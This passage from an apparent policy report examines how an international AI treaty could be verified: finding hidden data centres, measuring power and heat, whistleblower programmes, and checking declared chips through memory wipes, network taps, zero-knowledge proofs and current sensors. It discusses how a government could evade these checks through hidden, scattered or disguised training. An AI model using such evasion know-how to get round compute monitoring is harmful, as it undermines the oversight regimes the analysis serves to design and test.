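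### What a large site gives away

| Trace | Who can observe it | Does looking involve private people? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellites, planning offices, neighbours | Hardly |
| Grid connection | The electricity company; satellites, if there is a new substation | Only if the company also hands over household readings |
| Generators | Satellites, fuel suppliers, air-quality regulators | No |
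| Cooling equipment and water | Satellites, water companies | No |
| Heat | Thermal cameras on satellites or aircraft | Not at industrial scale |
| Network cables | Telecoms companies, intelligence agencies | Only if someone reads the traffic |
| Purchases of chips, transformers and chillers | Suppliers, customs offices | Mostly companies |
| Specialised staff | Colleagues, recruiters, intelligence agencies | Yes |

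Most of these traces come from heavy equipment, so observers can look for them without information about any individual. An electricity company could give inspectors a list of its largest customers and leave out everyone else. Staff are the exception, because somebody has to follow the careers of named people to notice that a country's best AI engineers have stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

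Private groups can see some of this too. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over Colossus 1, Elon Musk's AI data centre in Memphis, and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the site's location was already public.

### As big as a factory

An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists a lease at Colossus 1 of more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 chips, which is about the same power per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw the 14 megawatts given earlier, and 100,000 draw about 140 megawatts.

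| Site | Average power |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 14 MW |
| Steel mill melting a million tonnes of scrap a year | about 50 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 MW |
| Colossus 1, leased capacity | over 300 MW |
| Aluminium smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year | about 800 MW |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI site in September 2026 | about 950 MW, before cooling |

The factory figures are based on 450 kilowatt-hours per tonne of steel and 14,000 per tonne of aluminium. A site with 10,000 chips would stand out in a village but not in an industrial city, where a single steel mill may use more than three times as much electricity. Even 100,000 chips use much less than a big smelter.

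A given amount of computing power also needs less electricity over time, because newer chips do more work for each watt. Epoch AI forecasts that a project with the computing power of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts. That is about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, a fifth of the figure above. At that rate, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would draw less than 3 megawatts. Inspectors who looked only for sites above a fixed power draw would miss more computing power every year.

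### Mapping sites that nobody hides

Epoch also maps large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. Permits often list generators and floor space. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, so analysts can measure it and estimate how much heat the building has to shed.

Epoch's estimates for known sites look good. It estimates that the computers at Colossus 2 need 946 megawatts, and Musk says the site has 550,000 chips. That works out at 1.7 kilowatts per chip before cooling, which is plausible for Nvidia's newer models, which use more power. But Epoch acknowledges that it is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that together these could have significant computing power. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it.

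This kind of research depends heavily on what owners choose to disclose. The State of AI Report takes its count for Colossus 2 from one of Musk's social media posts, and many of its other figures from securities filings, press releases and supercomputer rankings. Newspaper reports can also be wrong, and the index dropped a reported cluster of 36,000 chips in Malaysia because it was inconsistent with the operator's own figures. The index's site-by-site counts cover only Nvidia chips and include no site in mainland China, although China probably had more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

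Success at finding announced sites is therefore weak evidence that analysts could find hidden ones. Analysts can check their work only against sites they know exist, so they could find 50 out of 50 and still miss every secret site. A government could run a fairer test by asking outside analysts to find one of its own unannounced military data centres, much as Britain tested challenge inspections at its nuclear weapons sites. Until someone does that, any estimate of how often satellites would detect a hidden site is mostly guesswork.

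### Factories, tunnels and scattered sites

A government could try to hide chips in an existing factory, underground or across many places. Each option conceals some traces but leaves others.

A data centre hidden in an existing factory is hard to detect remotely because the factory already has a building, a power line and lorry traffic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 5,000 industrial sites that draw at least 14 megawatts, and one of them contains a secret data centre. Suppose also that analysts have a method that flags 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 1 per cent of ordinary factories. They would flag about 50 ordinary factories, and probably the one hiding the data centre. If the data centre needed 140 megawatts and only 300 sites drew that much, they would flag about three ordinary factories. The example shows why remote sensing works best together with challenge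 inspections. Inspectors could visit four flagged sites within weeks, but fifty would take years under any inspection quota that governments are likely to accept.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* says that warnings of a violation should ideally be early and reliable. Satellite images can show construction before a site starts operating, but they are often ambiguous. Counting the chips inside gives reliable evidence, but it may come too late.

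An underground data centre is hidden from view, but it still needs electricity, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat that has to be removed. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, speculates that one could be housed in a military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing that shows signs of underground construction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The complex has an official reason for heavy security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

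Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that a government running a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence, which is true but applies equally to any secure site. American officials reasoned similarly about Iraq, taking gaps in the evidence as a sign of hidden weapons. A treaty would need a way to clear suspected sites as well as to identify them, and that probably means letting inspectors in.

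Researchers disagree about how well a secret programme could use scattered sites. Webster thinks it would want one enormous campus, because chips that are far apart lose time exchanging data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods to let many data centres act as one, and warn that a treaty might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. A government with its own fibre-optic cables should do much better, so that figure is only mildly reassuring.

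Scattering the chips also creates risks for the cheater. A hundred thousand chips split equally among twenty sites would draw 7 megawatts at each, about as much as a modest factory. But the cheater would have twenty buildings to guard and twenty crews who might talk. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being found would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). A single large site would face that much risk only if it were quite conspicuous.

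Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert building may be difficult to detect. They would still monitor both. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods.

The smuggling record suggests that chip tracking also has large gaps, so each method needs the other. Searchers can use the number of missing chips to estimate how large a power load to look for. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 50,000 missing H100s would need about 70 megawatts if all of them were running. If intelligence agencies can find no unexplained load of that size, the chips are more likely to be in warehouses, in pieces or scattered among small buyers.

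A complete shutdown would make hidden sites the main worry. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites, because better tools aren't ready. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what declared chips were computing, but they would depend more on the methods least able to rule out a secret site.

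### A data centre under a dam

Plan A includes a branch in which China cheats by building a covert AI project beneath a hydroelectric dam. Such a site would be hard for inspectors to detect because the turbines can power the chips without using the public grid, there is plenty of water for cooling, and guards and tunnels are normal at a dam.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has 0.25 per cent of the world's computing power, about one two-hundredth as much as everyone else uses for AI research. It would draw about 700 megawatts with H100s, but only about 140 with chips as efficient as those in Epoch's projection.

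On these assumptions the covert project fails mainly because it is slow. One reader on the forum LessWrong was baffled that the branch seemed to put the project's superintelligence in about 2044, when an unrestrained race would have produced one about a year after the pause began. The reader added that the project could use all the published research that Plan A requires. The AI Futures Project answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. The plan also tries to get progress from more chips instead of better methods, partly because methods, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project.

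That answer is reasonable if progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another reader thought researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make the size of the hidden site much less important.

The group also thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size, though it is less sure of this. In the scenario, those countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and verification technology that protects privacy. Nobody can count on either today, so this part of the forecast is a weak basis for a treaty that governments might sign in the next few years.

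A hidden data centre is less dangerous under Plan A than under a halt, because the declared companies keep advancing and a small covert project falls further behind them. One Plan A co-author said that in a long shutdown, a covert project with 100,000 chips might matter a great deal. By 2040 it could have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress, and be a few years from automating AI research.

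The reader who had proposed the shutdown, which included destroying advanced chip factories, was less worried. They thought there was an over 70 per cent chance that spies would uncover such a project, and doubted that a government frightened of AI would start one. Most of the chips would break after about five years, and the project would struggle to replace them. A third participant replied that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, since each government could still gain power by going somewhat further than the treaty allowed.

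The 70 per cent figure is one person's guess, and it applies to a world that has already stopped making advanced chips. The point about replacements is stronger. A halt that also controlled new chips would wear down a hidden stock over time, because a cheater would have less chance to restock from factories.

### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors can learn about an undeclared data centre from people who worked there, such as electricians, but not from sensors attached to declared chips. Baker and colleagues list three ways to learn from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three have precedents and need no new hardware.

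A whistleblower programme gives employees a confidential way to report violations to inspectors. Baker and colleagues envisage narrow, non-public reports, which should let an engineer reveal an undeclared cluster without exposing an employer's unrelated secrets. The engineer would also need protection from dismissal and prosecution. In a country that punishes informants, the only effective protection may be a way for the engineer and their family to leave.

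Inspectors can also choose people to interview, question them separately about where they worked last year, who paid them and what equipment they installed, and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. A reliable lie detector would also help governments find dissidents, so a treaty that relied on one would come closer to the surveillance state that critics fear than a treaty that relied on satellites.

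Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists a related objection to the idea that a company could automate AI research in secret: leaks become more likely as more people know about the development and as it becomes more important.

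The table shows how much loyalty affects the chance that at least one person speaks up within a year, assuming each decides independently. The first rate is invented, and the second is the earlier estimate of the rate at which senior staff defected from Biopreparat.

| People who know | If one in 1,000 speaks up each year | At Biopreparat's rate, one in 750,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.007% |
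| 500 | 39% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.7% |

In the open society column, a project with 500 informed staff would struggle to stay secret for three years. In the closed society column, even 5,000 people would probably keep the secret for decades. Biopreparat's rate probably understates the chance of a leak, because it counts only senior people who escaped abroad, and Soviet staff had no inspectors to call. Still, the difference between an open and a closed society affects the chance of exposure far more than a hundredfold increase in staff.

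Legal rights alone may do little to change this. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council the following March that only 10 of the 38 people asked had agreed to a private interview on the inspectors' terms. Inspectors couldn't tell whether those who refused feared for their relatives or had nothing to reveal.

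National intelligence may be the most useful of the three in a closed state, because it can be gathered without the host's permission. But other countries can't easily check what a spy agency tells them, and the agency may refuse to explain how it knows. A tip is therefore most useful when it leads to a site neutral inspectors can visit.

### How a hidden AI project compares with Biopreparat

Biopreparat is the obvious precedent for a large secret programme behind a civilian front. The AI column below describes a hypothetical project with 100,000 H100s.

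| | Biopreparat | Hidden AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 52 by Davis's count, many of them small | One, or perhaps a few dozen |
| Staff | At least 25,000 by the lower estimate | Perhaps a few hundred researchers, plus builders and technicians |
| Electricity | Probably nothing unusual for a drug company | 140 MW |
| Essential supplies | Fermenters and growth media, which also have ordinary uses | About $3 billion worth of chips from a handful of factories |
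| Product | Germs and weapons | A file |

An undeclared AI project is much easier to detect from its supplies and electricity use than a Soviet anthrax laboratory was in the 1970s. Nobody could have identified such a laboratory from the power grid, and no foreign supplier kept serial numbers for its fermenters.

An undeclared data centre is harder to detect through the people who work on it. Builders, electricians and guards would know that the site existed, but many of them could believe that it served a bank or an ordinary military network. Researchers could log in from elsewhere and might not know where the chips were. Perhaps a few dozen people would know both what the project was doing and where it was, compared with the thousands of scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, who knew at least part of the truth.

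A whistleblower programme that relied on AI researchers to come forward would miss some of the best witnesses, such as electricians. An electrician doesn't need to know anything about AI to report that a supposed pump factory has just installed 140 megawatts of new transformers.

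## Checking what declared chips are computing

An inspector who has found every data centre and counted its chips still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Workload verification means checking that declared chips run only the computations their operator says they run. How much an inspector has to see depends mostly on what the halt allows.

### What each rule requires inspectors to know

| What the halt allows | What inspectors must establish | What they have to learn about |
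|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all chips are off | The chips draw no power | Where the chips are |
| Inference only | Every output came from an approved, unchanged model | Traffic in and out of the chips |
| Training below a limit | How large each run was, and whether several runs belong together | Also training code, data and half-trained models |
| A capped share for AI research | What each computation was for | Also projects, staff and plans |

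If every chip has to be off, inspectors can check mostly with an electricity meter. A site with 10,000 H100s that still draws 1 per cent of its usual power could be running 100 of them, which would take about four months at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inspectors could prevent even that by unplugging the servers and sealing them. They would learn nothing about anyone's data, but nobody could use the AI either. David (in Somerville) says workload verification would let the data centres turn back on, and thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if the tools were closer to ready.

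Inference and training use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. To answer a question, a model performs forward passes, each of which takes in text and produces the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adds a calculation in the other direction, which changes the parameters. Inspectors enforcing an inference-only rule therefore want to know whether the parameters stay fixed.

Verification doesn't have to make training on declared chips impossible. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the world's chips are hidden, the optimistic figure in Plan A. If verification makes training on all the other chips a thousand times slower, the declared chips can train only about as much as the hidden ones, and slowing them further gains little. That slowdown would still be too weak to enforce a very low ceiling on training compute, because a state with 10 million H100s would keep the training capacity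 of 10,000, enough to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over a day.

### Limits on cables and memory

A frontier training run spreads one model over many racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), which constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Inference needs much less traffic between racks. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes removing the fast network that connects the racks.

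Racks also have an ordinary network for questions and answers, and it is fast enough to carry training traffic, so inspectors would have to cap its speed. A rack that answers in text probably needs a few megabytes a second. Suppose the cap is 10. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full set of corrections would take:

10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours

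If racks normally exchange corrections every ten seconds, the cap would make training about 10,000 times slower. But researchers have developed training methods that communicate far less. With such a method, the slowdown might be only about tenfold, according to a rough calculation that extrapolates from a much smaller model. The actual slowdown could be larger, because a frontier run would have to coordinate thousands of racks and there is little research on doing so over slow connections. The cap would also restrict some commercial services, since a limit that suits text would be too low for generating video.

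Inspectors could combine the cap with memory wipes. They fill a rack's entire memory with random data, then have the rack send it back. If all of it comes back correctly, the rack had no room to keep anything else, such as a half-trained model. The operator then reloads an approved model. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second and a wipe every day, a rack could take in at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, less than one full set of corrections.

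The engineering company Amodo Design has tested wiping on a rack. The first test took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. At that speed, a daily wipe would leave no time for work. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, or 3 per cent of the day, but that is a projection. Both methods help protect privacy because inspectors see cables and random numbers and never handle a prompt or a model.

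### Recording everything and checking a little

The most complete design on paper is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works like this:

1. A network tap, a simple device on the cable, copies everything that enters or leaves the servers.
2. The tap computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record. Inspectors receive only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
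3. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator can't predict which.
4. The operator loads those records into sealed computers on the site, which have no outside connection. They repeat the declared computation and compare the results.
5. The sealed computers release only an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the output came from an approved model.

If an operator later swaps in a different record, its hash won't match. If the chips were computing something else, the declared model won't reproduce the recorded output. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as overall FLOP or the split between training and inference, would be enough, and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. The draft's goal is a system that uses existing parts, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally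 less than 1 per cent.

Random checks are much more powerful here than in the visits to declared sites, because a training run consists of a huge number of small computations. Suppose no computation may be larger than a 1,000-token reply from a model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 3.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. A cheater would have to split a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP into about 29 billion pieces. If inspectors rerun one in every billion recorded computations, they can expect to draw about 29 of the pieces, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in a trillion. The risk of discovery reaches 50 per cent when the run is about 2 per cent complete.

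This assumes that the taps see all the traffic, that the limit on size holds, and that a false record always fails the check. Rounding complicates the last assumption. AI chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. Because an honest operator's computation may then fail to match, a dishonest operator can blame rounding for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern inference software is deterministic, and that a verifier who knows certain key factors can reproduce its output bit for bit. If that holds across the software that companies actually use, dishonest operators can no longer blame rounding.

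Someone also has to own the computers that repeat the work. If the inspectors do, they can trust the machines and read the program that ran, but the machines might leak the operator's secrets. Using the operator's machines avoids that leak but gives the inspectors no reliable view of the program. In principle, built-in security features could report what software the chips are running. *OVIG* (2026) calls this kind of attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist its own government.

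Reuter and colleagues propose a way around this, which they call compartmentalisation. Each output has to be reproducible from a fixed model, a small input and a small amount of computation. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, so reproducing the result of a training run on a trillion tokens would take about 2 terabytes of input. Splitting the run into small steps wouldn't do much to get around the limit, because each step needs the partly trained model from the step before as input, and for a large model that is 10 to 20 terabytes. Inspectors could therefore rule out large training runs by checking sizes, without reading any code. The margins are wide enough that it is worth seriously trying to break the scheme.

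### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a code that identifies one exact model without revealing its weights. After the model answers a question, the operator's computer generates a proof that this model produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof, and producing a valid one for a false statement is practically impossible if the system is sound.

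Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a working prototype called FlashProve and mentions checking limits on AI development as one possible use. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) gives these figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

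| | FlashProve's performance |
|---|---|
| Preparation, once per model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times as much per chip |

In July 2026, an analyst who tried such proofs on tiny models found that proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. FlashProve's overhead is more than 10,000 times smaller. The two measurements used different models and baselines, so the ratio is only a rough guide to progress.

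Proving every reply would still take dozens of chips for each chip that serves customers, but inspectors can ask for proofs of a random few. If proving a reply takes 94 times as much computing as producing it, a site that sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power can prove one reply in 94,000. Suppose the site answers a billion requests a day, each about as long as in the test. Inspectors would receive about 10,600 proofs a day, or 200 gigabytes, and could check them all on three processor threads. If the operator had faked 300,000 of that day's replies, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the faking would have freed only about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for other work.

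By the same arithmetic, the site could prove one token in a billion even with a millionfold overhead. Cryptographers consulted by another researcher objected that a proof may have to cover all the earlier tokens in a conversation, which could multiply the overhead by another 10,000.

The prototype has two weaknesses as a treaty tool. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all match. A fault in the checking software could make it accept a false proof, and a fault in the proving software could reveal information it is supposed to hide. More fundamentally, a valid proof shows where a reply came from but not what else the chips did that day. Inspectors would have to compare the proven work with the site's capacity. If the chips could have produced 100 million tokens a second and the records account for 80 million, inspectors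 would need an explanation for the remaining fifth.

### Measuring the current

Chips also draw power in patterns that depend on what they are computing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current to a GPU (a graphics processor, the most common kind of AI chip) with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. The monitor flags anything that doesn't resemble what the operator declared, so it needed no examples of cheating.

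The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Those detections are good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 2 per cent of episodes like these, though a government would have more time and money to devise disguises.

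The result depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the declared idle time, so the error was obvious. When the recording secretly included training, the monitor could later miss hidden training. As with Syria's chemical declaration, the party being checked had supplied the baseline. Inspectors would need to control the recording, perhaps making it just after a memory wipe, when the rack holds only an approved model. They would also need a new recording whenever the operator introduced a new kind of permitted work.

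### Checking the size of a training run

A limit on training compute takes more checking than a ban on training. Two runs of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP are each below a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>, but the two together exceed it if the second run starts from the model the first produced. Inspectors must therefore trace where every model came from as well as measure each run.

The usual approach is to save the model at intervals during training, record the data used, and repeat some of the steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that divides the model into blocks of layers and records the values that pass between them. The client receives hashes of these values and can later choose any layers and steps to recompute. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a method that also repeats selected stretches of training, but the auditor sees the disclosed state of the model.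 The paper also describes private proofs that cover LoRA fine-tuning, a form of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and needs relatively little computation. These proofs are far from able to cover a frontier training run.

Rounding is also a bigger obstacle in training. *OVIG* describes exact repetition as difficult to use in training software optimised for speed. A verifier can accept small differences instead, but a cheater may then hide changes within that margin. *OVIG* compares the corrections computed at individual steps and bases its tolerance on how much results differ between machines when nobody is cheating. These systems are meant mainly for customers who pay another company to train or adjust a model, whereas a treaty's checks would have to work against a government that designed its whole data centre to defeat them.

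Another option is to test the trained model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version would be good but worse than other ways to slow AI down. They object, among other things, that developers can game the score. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text. The operator may also have hidden a copy of the finished model before it is tested.

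### Is inference-only the right target?

Most of the strongest results so far concern inference, and the AI Futures Project recommends verifying an inference-only rule first and verifying permitted training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui accepts that checking training is arguably more demanding, but notes that it would allow some training to continue.

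How much that matters depends on what companies would lose. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Under an inference-only rule, the company would have to find customers for the rest of its chips or switch them off. It also couldn't retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft avoids this by allowing some post-training, so inspectors would need tools for checking training even under one of the strictest proposals.

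The distinction between training and inference may also become unclear, because an AI system can get better at a job by storing notes and reading them later, without any change to its parameters. Companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition of inference. Permitted inference could also produce training data for a hidden project.

It makes sense for engineers to start with inference-only checks, because a fixed model is much easier to verify. But if negotiators can offer only these checks, a government that won't accept a complete ban on training will have no agreement it can sign.

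### Auditing how companies use their chips

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a milder measure that could start before any treaty. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every rule short of switching the chips off requires these audited reports, because a company could use chips the auditors don't track to break the rule. Lifland also warns that delaying only training runs lets better methods pile up unused, which could produce a burst of progress when training resumes.

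*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure. The company logs every job with its owner, chip type, time, model and data. Software and staff then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not making AI more capable. An auditor checks the result. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for serving customers. A cap would reduce capability research to about 20 per cent and raise the customers' share to 51 per cent.

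In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

A brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board (United Nations, 2025) listed the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors could verify at the time or soon after. That assessment is fair for a company that faces penalties for lying to its auditors, but too optimistic for a government that controls both the company and the auditors.

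Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, that error would amount to 60,000 chips, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under five hours. Audits like these could support a slowdown but not a halt with a low compute ceiling.

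They also share the biological weapons treaty's problem of judging purpose. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capability research, so two companies could classify the same experiment differently.

### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's monitor and FlashProve work in the laboratory at the scale of a chip. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable at that scale, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour. Each alarm would therefore have to trigger an automatic check that needs little computing, such as repeating a few recorded computations. Amodo's memory wipe reached the scale of a rack but was far too slow. For a whole data centre, inspectors could rely today on counting chips, metering electricity and auditing the operator's records. Together, these methods can confirm a shutdown but can't reliably enforce an inference-only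 rule against a hostile state.

The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including with several of these methods.

Larger systems will also produce more accidental errors. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't by itself show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they accept every excuse, it won't deter anyone. The two sides would need to measure ordinary error rates before the treaty took effect and agree on what the operator must disclose after a failed check.

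Physical security is another expense. In Cankaya's design, someone continuously monitors who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and sensors listen for radio or sound signals that might carry data out. The sensors send inspectors only an alarm. Technicians would work under close watch, but people outside the building wouldn't be affected.

### Who could read users' conversations

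| Method | Users' conversations | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link limits and memory wipes | Not exposed | Not exposed | Parts of the network design |
| Current sensors | No text, but levels of activity | Not exposed | Possibly hints |
| Repeating work on inspectors' own computers | Sampled conversations exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Repeating work in sealed computers on site | Stay on site if the seal holds | Stay on site if the seal holds | Stay on site if the seal holds |
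| Zero-knowledge proofs | Could stay hidden | Hidden | The model's general structure is usually visible |
| Audited logs | Stored unless under zero retention | Not needed for the totals | Code and project descriptions |

A customer who checks a FlashProve proof already knows the question and the answer. An inspector shouldn't see either, so a version used to verify a treaty would have to hide them as well as the weights.

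Cankaya's design keeps confidential data, including encrypted copies, inside the building. If the sealing is imperfect, it protects large files much better than short texts. A malicious device that could smuggle out 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters. It would need four seconds to leak a 500-character question from a user, and not much longer to leak a paragraph explaining a new training method. Inspectors could reduce the risk by drawing small samples and erasing the sealed computers after each check.

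Dean and Larsen's logs would record the account that made each customer request and the full transcript, unless the customer has zero data retention. Many companies already keep such records, but an auditor would give governments a new way to obtain them. Verifying an inference-only halt doesn't require these logs, because an inspector can check whether an approved model produced a reply without knowing who asked or why. Sealed computers or zero-knowledge proofs could perform that check without showing the inspector any conversations.

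That protection could disappear without any change to the hardware. Cankaya wants the system to be flexible enough to also enforce a blacklist of uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, which would require the sealed computers to evaluate what users were saying. A government could ask for the same kind of evaluation to find dissidents. The treaty would therefore have to specify which questions the sealed computers may answer, and each side should be able to veto additions.

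## Small groups, personal computers and research

Inspectors, meters and satellites can monitor sites that could be registered or seen from outside. A few people with a few machines may never attract an inspector's attention, so the case for watching everyone looks most reasonable here. Private groups have made banned weapons before, and the best-known of them did so where neighbours could smell the work.

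### A sarin plant beside a village

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had first made sarin in 1993, four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and had built a plant at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Even if the convention had been in force, routine inspections would have been little help, because the sect was unlikely to declare the plant.

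People noticed a good deal before the attack:

| When | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer acting against the sect vanished with his wife and baby, and a sect badge lay in their flat | Police treated the family as missing |
| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the sect | Police suspected a local man who had raised the alarm |
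| July 1994 | Villagers at Kamikuishiki complained of foul fumes and withered plants | No raid |
| Late 1994 | Police found a residue of sarin in soil from the area | No raid |
| February 1995 | Sect members kidnapped a notary in Tokyo | Police planned a raid for 22 March |

The sect learned of the planned raid and attacked the underground two days before it.

Police held back for several reasons. Each force covered one prefecture, but the sect committed crimes in several. The sect was a registered religion, so officers feared accusations of persecution. And making sarin was not a crime in Japan until April 1995, the month after the attack.

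The main failure was that the police didn't use the powers they already had. Murder and kidnapping were already crimes, and the villagers had complained without any need for wiretaps. Japan did lack a law that would have let police act on the soil sample alone, and it had no police force that could easily combine the evidence. Closer monitoring of the public might even have made things worse, because the police in Matsumoto already suspected an innocent man. In 1999 Japan passed a law that lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. It was aimed at the remains of the sect rather than the general public.

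The warnings about Aum look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Aum was large for a small group, with thousands of followers and its own factory. A handful of people would have given neighbours fewer reasons to complain. A group training a forbidden AI model would also leave no chemical residue in the soil, unlike Aum.

### Leaving individuals to the police

Weapons treaties bind governments, and national law covers private individuals. The chemical weapons treaty requires each member to pass criminal laws that also apply to its citizens abroad, and the biological weapons treaty contains a similar duty in vaguer terms. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all countries, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw private efforts to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Police, rather than international inspectors, look for people who break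 these laws, usually after someone has reported something.

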